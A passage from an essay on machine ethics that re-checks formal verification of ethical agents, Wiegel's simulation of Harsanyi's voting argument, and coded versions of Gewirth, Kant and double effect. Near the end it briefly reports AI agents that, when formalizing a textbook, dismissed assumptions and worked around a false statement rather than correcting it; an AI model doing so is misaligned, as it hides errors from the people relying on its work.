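The researchers checked four properties, one for each concern. The agent should choose a plan that risks a collision with an aircraft only if every plan it has not yet tried also risks one. It should choose a plan that violates one of the other concerns only if every untried plan violates that concern or one further up the list. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. All four properties held, and each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

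The four properties do not cover ties. An agent that made an emergency landing instead of returning to base would satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though the landing involves two more violations. Dennis and colleagues say that more properties of this kind can show that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

The restriction to untried plans is more worrying for Dr. Elby's agent. In an earlier example, the agent's plan to refuse failed because the insurer's case number was missing, so it disclosed that Drostel had smoked. By then it had no untried plan left, so a property of this form would be true and the checker would find nothing wrong. Protecting Drostel also requires checking the unconditional property that the agent never reports the smoking without his consent.

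In another scenario, the brakes of the agent's aircraft fail on a runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The paper's text gives hitting the manned aircraft rank 4, the most serious, and damaging the agent's own aircraft rank 1. The printed program reverses these ranks, so it would make the agent continue towards the manned aircraft instead of turning left over the runway lights. The published checks cover only the scenario with the intruder. Checking the same kind of property here would have exposed the error, provided its writer had taken the ranks from the text and not from the program.

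An agent can pass every check on its beliefs and still choose a terrible plan if the planner omits a concern. For the prototype, the researchers wrote the planners' suggestions by hand, assumed that they knew every type of situation in advance, and left open how well the method would scale.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) adds that in exceptional circumstances a system may need planning or learning techniques that are inherently hard to verify. This design keeps such techniques outside the agent, so a language model could generate the plans. The proof would then cover the agent's choice of plan but not the model's list of what each plan might violate.

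### How likely is a leak?

When people pass information on, a probability may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. In *How Did They Know?*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Fisher used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely a message on a social network is to reach the wrong person.

Bob posts a message that Alice and Debbie can see but Charlie cannot. Charlie follows both women, and each has a 10% chance of forwarding it. The chance that Charlie receives it is

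1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

If Bob asks them not to repost it, and this lowers each woman's chance of doing so to 1%, Charlie's chance falls to just under 2%. In the last example, there is also a 9% chance that Debbie shares the message on a second network, where Charlie does not follow her. She has forgotten that a service automatically copies her posts from there to the first network. Her total chance of exposing the message is now 10%, and Charlie's chance of receiving it is

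1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109

Most of the remaining risk comes from the forgotten setting. An insurer could use similar calculations to decide which route to close first, but it would need realistic estimates of how its staff behave, because the probabilities in these examples are only illustrative. Dennis and colleagues report no state counts or running times, but they deposited their models in a public catalogue at the University of Liverpool, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

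The models follow a single message and do not combine different items. Dennis and colleagues leave that to future work. In their example, someone sends their location to one network and the names of their companions to another, so anyone who sees both knows where the companions are. The employee with the list of surcharges also learned Drostel's diagnosis by combining items. *Model-Checking Information Diffusion in Social Networks with PRISM* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2020) continued the work on how information spreads.

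### Getting the properties right

Model checking has since moved closer to the concepts used at Delft. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) start from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions instead of ranked concerns. They automatically build a model of an autonomous system from these and query it in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". They also test whether the computation is feasible.

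Someone still has to choose the right properties to check. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in formal methods can compare them with what the system is supposed to do. A physician could read "the agent never sends an answer after the patient has withdrawn consent" and confirm that this is what she wants. She might also notice that no property requires the agent to tell the patient his diagnosis.

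## A worked case: coding Harsanyi's argument about voting

Wiegel also used software agents to test a moral theory. Before he built the insurance program, he coded an argument by the economist John Harsanyi about utilitarianism, the view that morality is about maximizing everyone's total well-being, or social utility. Sen and Williams reprinted the essay containing this argument in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). An act utilitarian judges each act by its own results. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best results if all rule utilitarians followed it. Harsanyi claimed that rule utilitarians can cooperate where act utilitarians fail, and he illustrated this with a vote.

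### A thousand supporters who stay at home

Suppose 1,000 voters strongly favour a measure and 800 others will predictably vote against it. The measure passes if it gets a simple majority of the votes cast, and voting is slightly inconvenient.

An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given and asks which of her own options produces the most social utility. Her vote matters only if exactly 800 other supporters vote, because hers is then the 801st. Harsanyi thinks each supporter will find this extremely unlikely. Most of them therefore stay at home, and the measure fails.

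A rule utilitarian takes as given only the behaviour of people who are not rule utilitarians, such as the 800 opponents. She treats the choices of all rule utilitarians as one joint decision in which they must all follow the same strategy. If the 1,000 supporters are rule utilitarians, either all of them vote or none do. Social utility is higher if they all vote, so they do, and the measure passes without anyone organizing them. Harsanyi adds the condition, in brackets, that the rules do not permit mixed strategies, which leave the choice to chance, for instance to the roll of a die.

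Harsanyi concludes too quickly that a vote unlikely to matter is not worth casting. The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* examines another of his examples, in which a measure passes only if all 1,000 voters turn out. If voting lowers each person's utility by 1 unit and the measure is worth 2,000, an act utilitarian should vote if there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that the other 999 will. Harsanyi thought she would need to be reasonably sure that they would.

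Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about large elections. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue that for people who care about others, the expected benefit of voting hardly depends on the size of the electorate. A single vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger electorate, but more people benefit if it is. *Altruism and Voting* derives substantial turnout from concern for others combined with uncertainty about how many people will vote, without assuming any civic duty.

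These arguments depend on uncertainty. If every supporter is certain that no other supporter will vote, each is right to stay at home. But it is just as consistent for exactly 801 supporters to vote, since each of them is then decisive and the other 199 are not needed. This would be even better than the rule utilitarians' result, because it spares 199 people the inconvenience of voting. Act utilitarianism alone does not determine which outcome will occur, and a program has to produce one of them.

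### Nine steps from theory to experiment

Wiegel followed a general method for turning a philosophical theory into an experiment. He found the same steps in earlier work by Paul Thagard, who modelled how scientific theories replace one another, and Peter Danielson, whose programs tested moral strategies in simple games. Applied to the vote, the steps are:

1. Break the theory into parts, such as the two decision rules and the prediction that rule utilitarians will do better.
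2. Choose a concrete case, here a vote between two parties.
3. Translate the theory into an intermediate framework, here the BDI model.
4. Translate the case into the same framework, so that voters have beliefs about one another and intentions to vote or not.
5. Program the general elements, such as agents, groups and games.
6. Fill in the values for the case, such as the number of agents on each side.
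7. Run the program and record the settings and results.
8. Translate the results back into the terms of the theory.
9. Use them to confirm, refine or reject the theory.

The intermediate framework is necessary because a computer has no built-in concept of voting, or even of telling somebody something. Before one agent can tell another how it will vote, the programmer has to define what telling and hearing consist of, which a philosopher can leave to the reader.

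Wiegel wrote this program in ordinary Java, not JACK. He got stuck at steps 2 to 4 because Harsanyi's example lacked things the agents needed, and he had to go back and add them.

### What Wiegel had to add

Harsanyi's example contains no amounts of utility, so Wiegel chose some:

| | The agent's side wins | The agent's side loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does something else | 50 | 10 |
| The agent votes | 40 | 0 |

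Winning is thus worth 40 to each agent on the winning side, and the time spent voting is worth 10.

The harder problem was how to code an act utilitarian's beliefs about the other voters. Suppose agents A and B are both act utilitarians. To decide whether to vote, A must predict what B will do, but B's choice depends on what B predicts A will do. If A predicts B's choice by running B's decision procedure, that procedure runs A's, which runs B's again, and the program never reaches an answer. Danielson had encountered the same loop when two of his players each tried to find out the other's move before choosing their own.

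Rule utilitarians avoid the loop because they settle all their choices together, but they have to know who the other rule utilitarians are. Wiegel complains that Harsanyi simply gives them this knowledge and gives the act utilitarians nothing comparable.

Ordinary elections pose a related puzzle. If no vote is likely to matter, nobody votes, but then a single vote would decide the election, so everybody should vote. Owen and Grofman (1984), in *To vote or not to vote*, resolve this with mixed strategies, in which each citizen votes with a small probability.

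Wiegel instead let the agents meet in random groups before each vote and ask about each other's type and intention. Asking reduces an agent's utility. Each agent then scales up the answers to the whole population. In a group of 5 out of 20, for example, every supporter who intends to vote counts as four.

But an agent that needs the others' answers before it can form an intention cannot answer their questions. Wiegel therefore gave each agent a random initial inclination to vote or not. He also added a tolerance margin, because an estimate from a small group is rarely exact. Experimenters can adjust all these values to test different assumptions.

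### Three decision rules

Wiegel compared three rules for turning an estimate into a decision. Under rule 1, which is meant to be Harsanyi's, an agent votes only if it expects its vote to be decisive. Rule 2 widens the range in which an agent treats its vote as decisive. Under rule 3, an agent keeps its current intention if the result looks close, votes if its side seems to be clearly losing, and stays home if its side seems to be clearly winning.

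In a population of 80, where 41 is a majority, a margin of 3.5 gives the following decisions:

| Other supporters the agent expects to vote | Rule 1 (no added margin) | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or fewer | stay at home | stay at home | vote |
| 38 to 44 | vote only if the number is 40 | vote | keep the current intention |
| 45 or more | stay at home | stay at home | stay at home |

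As Harsanyi predicted, act utilitarians who followed rule 1 never won, even when they were the majority. With rule 2 they won some of the votes. With rule 3 and a margin of about 3.5 or more, they won almost every time they had the majority. Wiegel reports that this threshold did not depend on the size of the population, although the two runs he prints have only 80 and 20 agents, far fewer than Harsanyi's 1,800. He does not explain why groups containing an eighth or half of the population did better than groups containing a quarter.

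He is inconsistent about how much the initial inclination to vote matters. In the chapter's summary he says it has a large impact, but in the results section he calls the impact slight and adds that rule 3 wins even if nobody is inclined to vote at first.

Whether rule 3 can do that depends on timing. Suppose 48 supporters have accurate estimates and none intends to vote. Each expects a clear defeat, so all 48 switch to voting. If they apply the rule again after a second round of questions, each finds more than enough support, so all switch back and they lose. If they apply it only once, they win, but a group whose members are all inclined to vote at first would then lose, because each would stay at home. The rule can handle both groups if the agents change their minds one at a time and stop when the result looks close. Wiegel does not specify the order, so the program must have filled this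 gap too.

### Checking the published run

Wiegel's main example has 48 act utilitarians and 32 rule utilitarians in six rounds of voting. The act utilitarians use rule 3 with a margin of 3.5, and their initial inclination to vote is 0.8. Before each vote they ask around twice, at a cost of 1 each time.

An act utilitarian who votes and wins therefore gets 40 − 2 = 38, and one who stays at home and wins gets 50 − 2 = 48. Over six votes, the totals are 228 and 288, the lowest and highest scores that Wiegel reports. A score of 288 is possible only if the act utilitarians won all six votes.

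Their average score was 243, 15 more than the score for voting every time. Each vote an agent skips adds 10 to its score, so the average agent skipped 1.5 of the six votes. This means that about 12 of the 48 agents were absent each time and 36 voted.

Thirty-six votes are enough to beat 32, but fewer than the 41 that the agents were aiming for. If the program had required 41 votes, no more than 7 supporters could have stayed home each time, and the average could not have exceeded 237. The program seems to have required only a majority of the votes cast, while its agents aimed for a majority of the whole population. The other printed run, with 12 act utilitarians against 8 rule utilitarians, has the same discrepancy. Requiring a majority of all 20 agents would limit the average to 233, but the reported average is 235.

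Wiegel compares the 243 with 240, the score that 48 rule utilitarians would get by winning six votes at 40 each. He calculated the 240 rather than taking it from a run, since the rule utilitarians were the minority in both printed runs and scored 0.

The act utilitarians' lead of 3 points depends on how many points are deducted for each enquiry. Wiegel first proposes a deduction of 2. With that deduction, the same votes would have given them an average of 231, well below the rule utilitarians' average. He presents it as a finding that larger deductions favour rule utilitarians, but this follows from arithmetic alone. His act utilitarians always enquire, however large the deduction, so increasing it only lowers their score.

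The experiment also lacks a comparison with agents that ask nobody. If a majority of the votes cast decides, the expected scores for 48 supporters against 32 opponents are easy to calculate:

| What the 48 supporters do | Average score over six votes |
|---|---|
| All vote every time | 240 |
| Follow rule 3 and ask twice before each vote (Wiegel's run) | 243 |
| Each votes with a chance of 80% and asks nobody | about 247 |
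| Each rolls a die, votes unless it shows a six, and asks nobody | about 249 |

Agents that followed their first inclination of 0.8 would therefore have done slightly better than agents that paid for information. Asking is more useful when the first inclination is badly wrong, for instance when nobody intends to vote.

All rule utilitarians could adopt the die as their common strategy and again do better than the act utilitarians, which is why Harsanyi's condition about mixed strategies matters. In his example, if each of the 1,000 supporters had a 10% chance of staying at home, about 100 would be spared the trouble of voting and the measure would almost certainly still pass.

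### Did the program test Harsanyi's theory?

In Harsanyi's text, as Sen and Williams print it, voter 801 is decisive because only votes cast count. Wiegel's version of the rule requires a majority of all 1,800 people, so voter 901 is decisive. An agent that knows exactly 800 other supporters will vote is in the one situation where Harsanyi's act utilitarian would certainly vote, but under rule 1 it stays at home. The failure of rule 1 therefore does not test Harsanyi's prediction.

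The mistake may have helped rule 3. In the run with 80 agents, the agents needed 33 votes to beat the opponents but aimed for 41, which gave them eight to spare. If they had aimed for 33 with the same margin, they would have kept their intentions when they expected only 30 supporters to vote, and might have lost.

The agents also differ from utilitarians in what they value. Harsanyi's act and rule utilitarians both maximize social utility, but Wiegel's formula for the act utilitarian uses the agent's own payoff. When the 48 win instead of the 32, 16 more people gain 40 each, so the total rises by 640. Since a vote costs 10, an act utilitarian should vote if the chance of being decisive is more than 1 in 64. An agent that counts only its own gain of 40 should vote only if that chance is more than 1 in 4.

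The three decision rules depend only on the expected number of voters and the margin, not on the payoffs. If winning were worth 40 million instead of 40, the agents would vote exactly as before, even though Harsanyi had mentioned that losing the vote might be disastrous for society.

The program's rule utilitarians do not match the theory either. They always vote, even when they are certain to lose. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians would compare everybody voting with nobody voting, and a minority sure of defeat would stay at home and collect 10 each. Their opposition to the act utilitarians is also odd, because both groups want the highest total utility. If they agree on the payoffs, the 32 should want the 48 to win.

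### Wiegel's replies to objections

Wiegel anticipates the complaint that it was unfair to deny the rule utilitarians mixed strategies. He accepts it and says that adding mixed strategies would make an interesting further experiment. He also thinks that the more conditions a rule contains, the harder it is to distinguish following the rule from judging each act separately. But the die strategy has no such conditions, so this reply does not apply to it.

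Another objection is that Harsanyi never meant his short example to be a complete theory. Wiegel answers that Harsanyi drew bold conclusions from it and owed his readers the arguments for them. Wiegel and van den Berg (2007) repeated the charge in *Experimental Computational Philosophy*, a conference paper on the experiment, calling the theory underspecified. This is fair about the act utilitarians' beliefs, but Harsanyi was careful about cooperation. He claimed only that act utilitarians could not achieve it without explicit agreement and perhaps an expensive effort to organize it. Wiegel says his agents disprove this by coordinating spontaneously. But they succeed by questioning one another before every vote and paying for the answers, which is close to the exception Harsanyi allowed.

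The third objection is that a wide margin is irrational, because an agent that expects its side to win or lose by several votes should do something else with its time. Wiegel replies that the agent's information may be wrong, that the strategy does better over a series of votes, and that it does well if the aim is to score more than others. The appeal to uncertainty is reasonable, but a utilitarian has no reason to care about scoring more than others.

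### Is rule 3 still act utilitarian?

Wiegel believes that rule 3 keeps the character of act utilitarianism and only takes uncertainty into account. He admits that it is hard to justify why an agent votes when it expects to lose clearly. If an agent on the side of the 48 is confident that only 10 other supporters will vote, its own vote cannot beat 32 opponents. An act utilitarian would stay at home, but under rule 3 the agent votes.

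The rule also goes wrong when the result is close. Suppose an agent intends to stay at home and expects exactly 40 others to vote. The program's target is 41 votes, so the agent's vote would be decisive and an act utilitarian would vote. Under rule 3, the agent keeps its intention and stays at home.

Rule 3 is therefore not an act-utilitarian rule. Wiegel calls it rational because the agents win their votes, but they win because enough of them follow the same rule. A rule utilitarian would defend it on those grounds.

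Uncertainty can still give act utilitarians a reason to vote. Suppose a supporter thinks that between 27 and 46 other supporters will vote, with each number equally likely. Her vote is decisive if exactly 32 of them vote, which has a 1 in 20 chance. That is well above the break-even chance of 1 in 64, so she should vote. The whole group also has a stable mixed strategy. If each of the 48 votes with a chance of about 81%, each vote has a 1 in 64 chance of being decisive, and no individual can raise the expected total by acting differently. They would win about 98% of the time without communicating. Nobody voting is also stable, so Harsanyi is right that act utilitarians may fail to coordinate, but he is wrong to treat failure as the expected result.

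Wiegel concludes that, with respect to information, act and rule utilitarianism are two ends of one scale, which differ in how hard they assume information is to get. His program does contain such a scale, because widening the margin of rule 2 far enough turns it into "always vote". But the two theories still differ when everyone has perfect information without effort. Act utilitarians who know that no other supporter will vote all stay at home, and none of them has made a mistake. Rule utilitarians with the same payoffs all vote, however hard information is to get, because they choose for the whole group.

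## Does coding show that a moral theory must be complete?

Wiegel had to give Harsanyi's voters payoffs, a way of questioning one another and a rule for handling uncertain answers before they could vote. Harsanyi's text lacked these, so Wiegel called the theory underspecified. He had also had to make decisions that the wording of the prohibition on killing and the duty to inform left open. He concludes more generally that philosophers can write that a duty holds "other things being equal", but programmers have to specify which other things matter and what the agent should do when they are not equal.

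### From a missing instruction to a defective theory

A computer needs an "exact and complete instruction", Wiegel writes, because it knows nothing about its subject. Most moral theories rely instead on knowledge that experts share and may find hard to spell out. Suppose a programmer has to code the rule that physicians keep their patients' secrets, other things being equal, and Dr. Elby has noticed Drostel's false answer about smoking. The argument against the rule would be:

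1. The program must settle every case it meets, including this one.
2. The rule as written does not settle it, because it does not specify whether a false answer makes things unequal.
3. Therefore the rule is defective.

The conclusion requires a further premise, for example that a moral theory should contain everything a program needs to apply it.

Nobody holds scientific theories to that standard. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. A programmer who simulates the solar system must add the planets' masses, their starting positions and the length of each time step, but the law is not defective for leaving these out. Similarly, utilitarianism requires people to maximize total utility, but the programmer must supply the payoffs in the voting program because how much of a nuisance voting is depends on the voters.

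Sometimes the most interesting part of a model is a number that the theory leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020) describes a model by Hegselmann and Krause in which simulated people repeatedly average their opinions with others that are close enough to their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical run with a cut-off of 0.15 ends in two permanent camps, and one with a cut-off of 0.25 ends in consensus. The idea that people listen to the like-minded does not determine which outcome occurs, so the programmer had to choose a cut-off, and learned something about polarization by varying it.

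Ranking truth against privacy is different, since a programmer could not find out by measurement which matters more. Even so, a theory that lacks this ranking need not be defective. W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties and that no general ranking settles the conflicts between them. A programmer who invents a ranking to get Ross's theory running has coded a different theory. Ross's theory would be defective only if he claimed that it ranked the duties and it did not. A more plausible premise is therefore that a theory should contain everything its proponents claim it provides. Applying this premise requires reading those claims as well as trying to code the theory.

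### Gewirth's missing premises

Some theories claim a great deal. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of contradicting herself, that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
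5. So I have a claim-right to them.
6. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, coded the argument in Isabelle. To get from line 4 to line 5, they had to add three premises:

- If something is possible and necessarily good from an agent's point of view, it ought to be the case.
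- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Something is impossible exactly when somebody interferes with it.

With these additions, the proof succeeds. I ought to have freedom and well-being, so it ought to be possible for me to have them, so nobody should interfere with them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim-right as this requirement that nobody interfere. An ordinary laptop checks the whole proof in less than a second.

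Benzmüller and colleagues describe the problems that the provers helped to find as minor. That is a fair description of the premise about possibility, which is close to Gewirth's own text. The premise about interference has a strange consequence: if an illness makes Drostel's well-being impossible, then somebody is interfering with him. The premise about goodness is not minor, because it leads from what an agent needs to what ought to be, and many critics think the argument fails at that step. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it.

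Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to decide what Gewirth meant by calling his conclusion necessary. They chose the philosopher David Kaplan's notion of validity, on which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been elsewhere.

The missing premises are a fault by Gewirth's own standard, because he claimed that denying the conclusion is self-contradictory. An opponent can reject the premise about goodness without contradicting herself. That premise and the conclusion may still be true.

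### Two programs for Kant's test

Under Kant's test, a maxim (a principle on which a person acts) is permissible only if one can will that everyone act on it. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, coded this test in about 100 lines on top of an existing deontic logic.

Singh first had to decide what makes a maxim fail. On one interpretation, a maxim fails if universal adoption would make the act impossible. If everyone made false promises, for example, promising would die out. But killing would still be possible if everyone did it, so murder is hard to forbid on this interpretation. Singh chose the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, on which a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat its purpose.

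Singh discovered that the test led to a contradiction when she applied it to maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She added a condition that the circumstances must not already contain the act or the goal. She had not found this condition in the philosophical literature, and she suggests that such maxims fail to guide action. Coding helped here by exposing a real contradiction in a case that a human reader would probably have passed over as silly.

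Another gap remained. The maxim of lying for easy money whenever one's name is John Doe passes the test, because few people have that name and their lies would not destroy trust. The programmer has to exclude the name as morally irrelevant, but Singh has no general method for deciding which circumstances are relevant.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses the same interpretation but limits a maxim to an act and a purpose, leaving out circumstances partly to prevent this kind of tailoring. Two programmers who agreed about how to interpret Kant therefore dealt with the same gap in opposite ways. Coding forced them to choose, but it did not determine which choice they made. The output of Olson's program also depends on how somebody describes the act. The program prohibits murdering a rival for a job, but he admits that it might permit "destroying a collection of cells", which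 truly describes the same murder.

Singh's program also covers Kant's example of the murderer at the door. Korsgaard thinks one may lie to the murderer because he is concealing his intentions. The program derives the same conclusion without using her reasoning. According to a comment in the code, the assumptions taken from her argument are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof does not use them.

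### Double effect and the programmer's numbers

The doctrine of double effect permits some acts that cause harm as well as good. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Diverting it would kill one person on another track, while pushing someone in front of it would stop it but kill him. The doctrine permits diverting the trolley, because the death is a side effect, and forbids pushing the person, because his death is a means of saving the others.

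Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a program that gives these two verdicts. The doctrine left them much to supply:

| Condition in the doctrine | What the programmers supplied |
|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden in itself | a ranking of acts from forbidden to obligatory |
| The good outweighs the harm by a significant amount | a value of −1 for each death, a threshold of 0.5 and a time horizon |
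| The agent intends the good and not the harm | a stated duty to save both people, from which the program derives the intention |
| The harm is not a means to the good | a definition of "means" |
| The agent would rather not be in this situation | nothing, because it was too hard to code |

Under their definition, a bad effect is a means to a good one if the good effect would not occur without the people and things involved in the bad one. Harm to a person pushed to stop the trolley is therefore a means, because the trolley would not stop without that person, whereas harm to a person on the other track is not, because diverting the trolley would save two lives even if that track were empty.

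Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition becomes unintuitive when the same thing is involved in both effects, which happens very often in medicine. Suppose chemotherapy makes a patient lose her hair and then cures her. Because there would be no cure without the patient, the definition counts her hair loss as a means to the cure, and the program would forbid the treatment. A physician who applies the doctrine from a textbook would not make this mistake, even though the textbook does not define "means" either.

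The numbers matter as well. The program adds up the net benefit at every moment until the time horizon. A lasting net benefit of 0.1 therefore reaches 0.5 after five moments, which is not above the threshold, and 0.6 after six, which is. Extending the horizon by one moment can thus make an act permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who set out to code one doctrine, ended up with a family of them, and they say that readers can choose whichever strength suits them.

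### Defaults are moral choices

A programmer may also make a moral choice by leaving a setting alone. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) observes that even the simplest utilitarian program raises philosophical questions, including how much future welfare should count. If the program discounts future welfare by 3% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. A programmer who has never thought about discounting will probably leave it out and so give future people full weight, which may be right but has long been disputed.

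Olson's program treats a maxim as impermissible unless it can prove the maxim permissible, but this cautious default does not guard against missing background facts. A maxim counts as permissible whenever no contradiction follows from everyone adopting it, and finding a contradiction takes background facts. To condemn a false promise to repay travel money, Olson supplies three: somebody else wants travel money too, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if people do not make false ones. If the programmer forgets the last fact, the contradiction no longer follows and the false promise counts as permissible.

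A program can also have all its facts and settings and still express the wrong duty. Olson derives a duty to help others by showing that it is impermissible to pursue one's own leisure by never helping anyone. Because his formulas always include a purpose, the derived duty is to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*, but he reads it simply as a duty to help.

Some programmers avoid committing to one theory. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) designed a planner that can apply several theories at once, and tested it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Each theory needs its own description of the situation, with numerical values for utilitarianism, duties for deontology and character for virtue ethics. The programmer must also decide what the planner should do when the theories disagree, which none of the theories was written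 to settle.

### Whose gap is it?

A programmer may fail to find an instruction that a theory does contain. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that translate a logic textbook into a language for checking proofs. Textbooks often introduce an assumption far from where they use it, and the agents missed or dismissed such assumptions. The mistake surfaced only when the agents later failed to prove a theorem. They also sometimes inherited a false statement and worked around it instead of correcting it.

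Moral philosophers write in the same way, and programmers who implement their theories can make the same mistakes. Harsanyi's text specifies *social* utility, so Wiegel contradicted it rather than filling a gap in it when he coded act utilitarians who count only their own payoffs. A careful reader, preferably one who supports the theory, therefore needs to check any claim that it is underspecified.

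### Programs that leave a question open

A program does not have to settle every case. It can return "unknown", as agents with open-world belief sets do, and pass the question to Dr. Elby. The programmer still has to decide what happens if she is on holiday. For example, the insurer might get no reply until she returns. The program then has an instruction for every case without having a moral verdict on every case. The delay may harm Drostel, whose application is waiting, so the program cannot avoid affecting him, but the theory behind it can leave open whether he should have been kept waiting.

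Default logic can express something close to "other things being equal". A programmer can make secrecy the default for physicians and add exceptions later, without listing them all at the start. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller likewise used a logic in which obligations can give way as circumstances change.

The coded default, however, differs somewhat from the philosopher's phrase "other things being equal." The phrase states when the duty really holds, so it covers every relevant fact, including those nobody has noticed. Under the default, an agent acts on the information it has, keeping the secret unless it has *stored* a reason not to. If a court order is lying unopened in Dr. Elby's mailbox, other things are no longer equal, but her agent's default still applies.

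### What makes an act right and how to choose one

The philosopher R. Eugene Bales made a related distinction in a 1971 article on act utilitarianism. Critics had complained that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act before doing it. Bales answered that they had confused a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, with a decision procedure, which tells people how to choose. A theory can offer the criterion without the procedure. Similarly, "the patient is cured if no cancer cells remain" defines a cure without telling a doctor how to look for the cells.

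In Harsanyi's example, under the act-utilitarian criterion, a supporter should vote if exactly 800 others do, and stay at home if 700 or 900 do. The criterion settles each case whether or not she knows the number. The random groups, the tolerance margin and the three decision rules that Wiegel added are parts of a procedure for deciding, not of the criterion.

This does not fully answer the charge against Harsanyi. His criterion was complete enough, but he also predicted that act utilitarians would stay at home, and that prediction needed a fuller account of how people decide.

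A program can also use a criterion that no agent in it could follow. The voting program has access to every vote, so it could calculate afterwards what each agent ought to have done and score the decision rules accordingly. An insurer needs a procedure for deciding what to do beforehand, so for its purposes a theory without one is incomplete, even if the theory is true. For example, even if Dr. Elby's disclosure is right when it does more good than harm, her agent cannot use that criterion alone to decide what to send on Monday morning.

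### Judgement without rules

Some philosophers think the missing instructions do not exist. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone writes down a good person's outlook as a set of rules, cases will arise in which applying the rules mechanically is plainly wrong. Jonathan Dancy's explanation in *Moral Reasons* (1993) is that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may not do so in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if he stole it from a library. Similarly, a patient's wish for secrecy normally counts against telling his partner about his infection, but it may count in favour of telling her if he wants secrecy so that he can go on exposing her to it.

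McDowell and Dancy predict that a programmer will fail to finish the rules, so such a failure is no evidence against their view. Their view is also hard to test by programming, because a fixed list of rules might work well enough for years in a narrow setting such as the insurance office, and they could still say that the difficult case had not arrived.

A program can make moral judgements without containing a fully specified moral theory, because a neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Delphi, which Singh discusses, learned to answer moral questions from a large collection of human judgements. It is a poor moral adviser. An early version approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could trace this answer to a principle and correct it.

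A trained network could be called a rule too, since its exact calculations completely specify its behaviour. But those calculations don't make the theory any more complete, because nobody derived them from a moral theory and no person could follow them as one.

### Danielson's impossible players

In his introduction, Wiegel writes that a theory found to be "procedurally impossible" cannot be a proper theory, which is a stronger claim than calling theories underspecified. His main example of this kind of research is Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992).

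Danielson tested the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to cooperate with people who will cooperate in return. He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. His players were programs that could examine each other. The most natural version of Gauthier's cooperator found out what its opponent would do and cooperated only if the opponent would. When two such players met, they entered the endless loop of prediction that Wiegel later had to avoid in his voting program, so neither ever moved.

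This was a serious discovery because cooperation between such people was exactly what Gauthier wanted to explain. But the loop ruled out only one way of coding his idea. Danielson also considered players that compare the text of their programs and cooperate if the texts match, which requires no prediction. That solution is fragile because two players with the same principles but different wording don't cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász and colleagues, 2014) presents a better solution, in which a player looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that two of these players can each find such a proof, so they cooperate.

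A failed program does not show that a moral theory is impossible to implement, because it rules out only one way of coding the theory. For example, anyone who had rejected conditional cooperation as procedurally impossible in 1992 would have been wrong.

Danielson's other result, which came from players that worked, is harder for Gauthier to answer. A player that cooperated with conditional cooperators but cheated those who cooperated with everybody did better than one that cooperated with both. This is awkward for an argument that self-interest leads to morality, because exploiting the innocent apparently serves self-interest.

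### Does difficulty count against a theory?

Wiegel's milder position is that a theory nobody can implement is deficient, though not necessarily wrong. This is reasonable for a theory meant to guide software, but less so for one written for people, who can use shared knowledge that a computer lacks. It would also be odd to count ease of implementation in a theory's favour, since a bad rule such as "Always do what the insurer wants" is easy to code.

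He defended a bolder proposition with his thesis, that a moral epistemology (an account of how people know what is right) is more likely to be fruitless the harder it is to implement. In another proposition, he expects experimental philosophy to support naturalism, which treats morality as part of the natural world, at the expense of views such as intuitionism, which holds that people grasp some moral truths directly.

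The difficulty of coding a moral account is evidence that the account is fruitless only if fruitless accounts are harder to code than fruitful ones. In 2007, nearly everything people do without explicit rules was hard to code, including recognizing a cat in a photograph. People had been recognizing cats for thousands of years, so the difficulty was due to the limits of software and didn't show that people misunderstood cats or eyesight.

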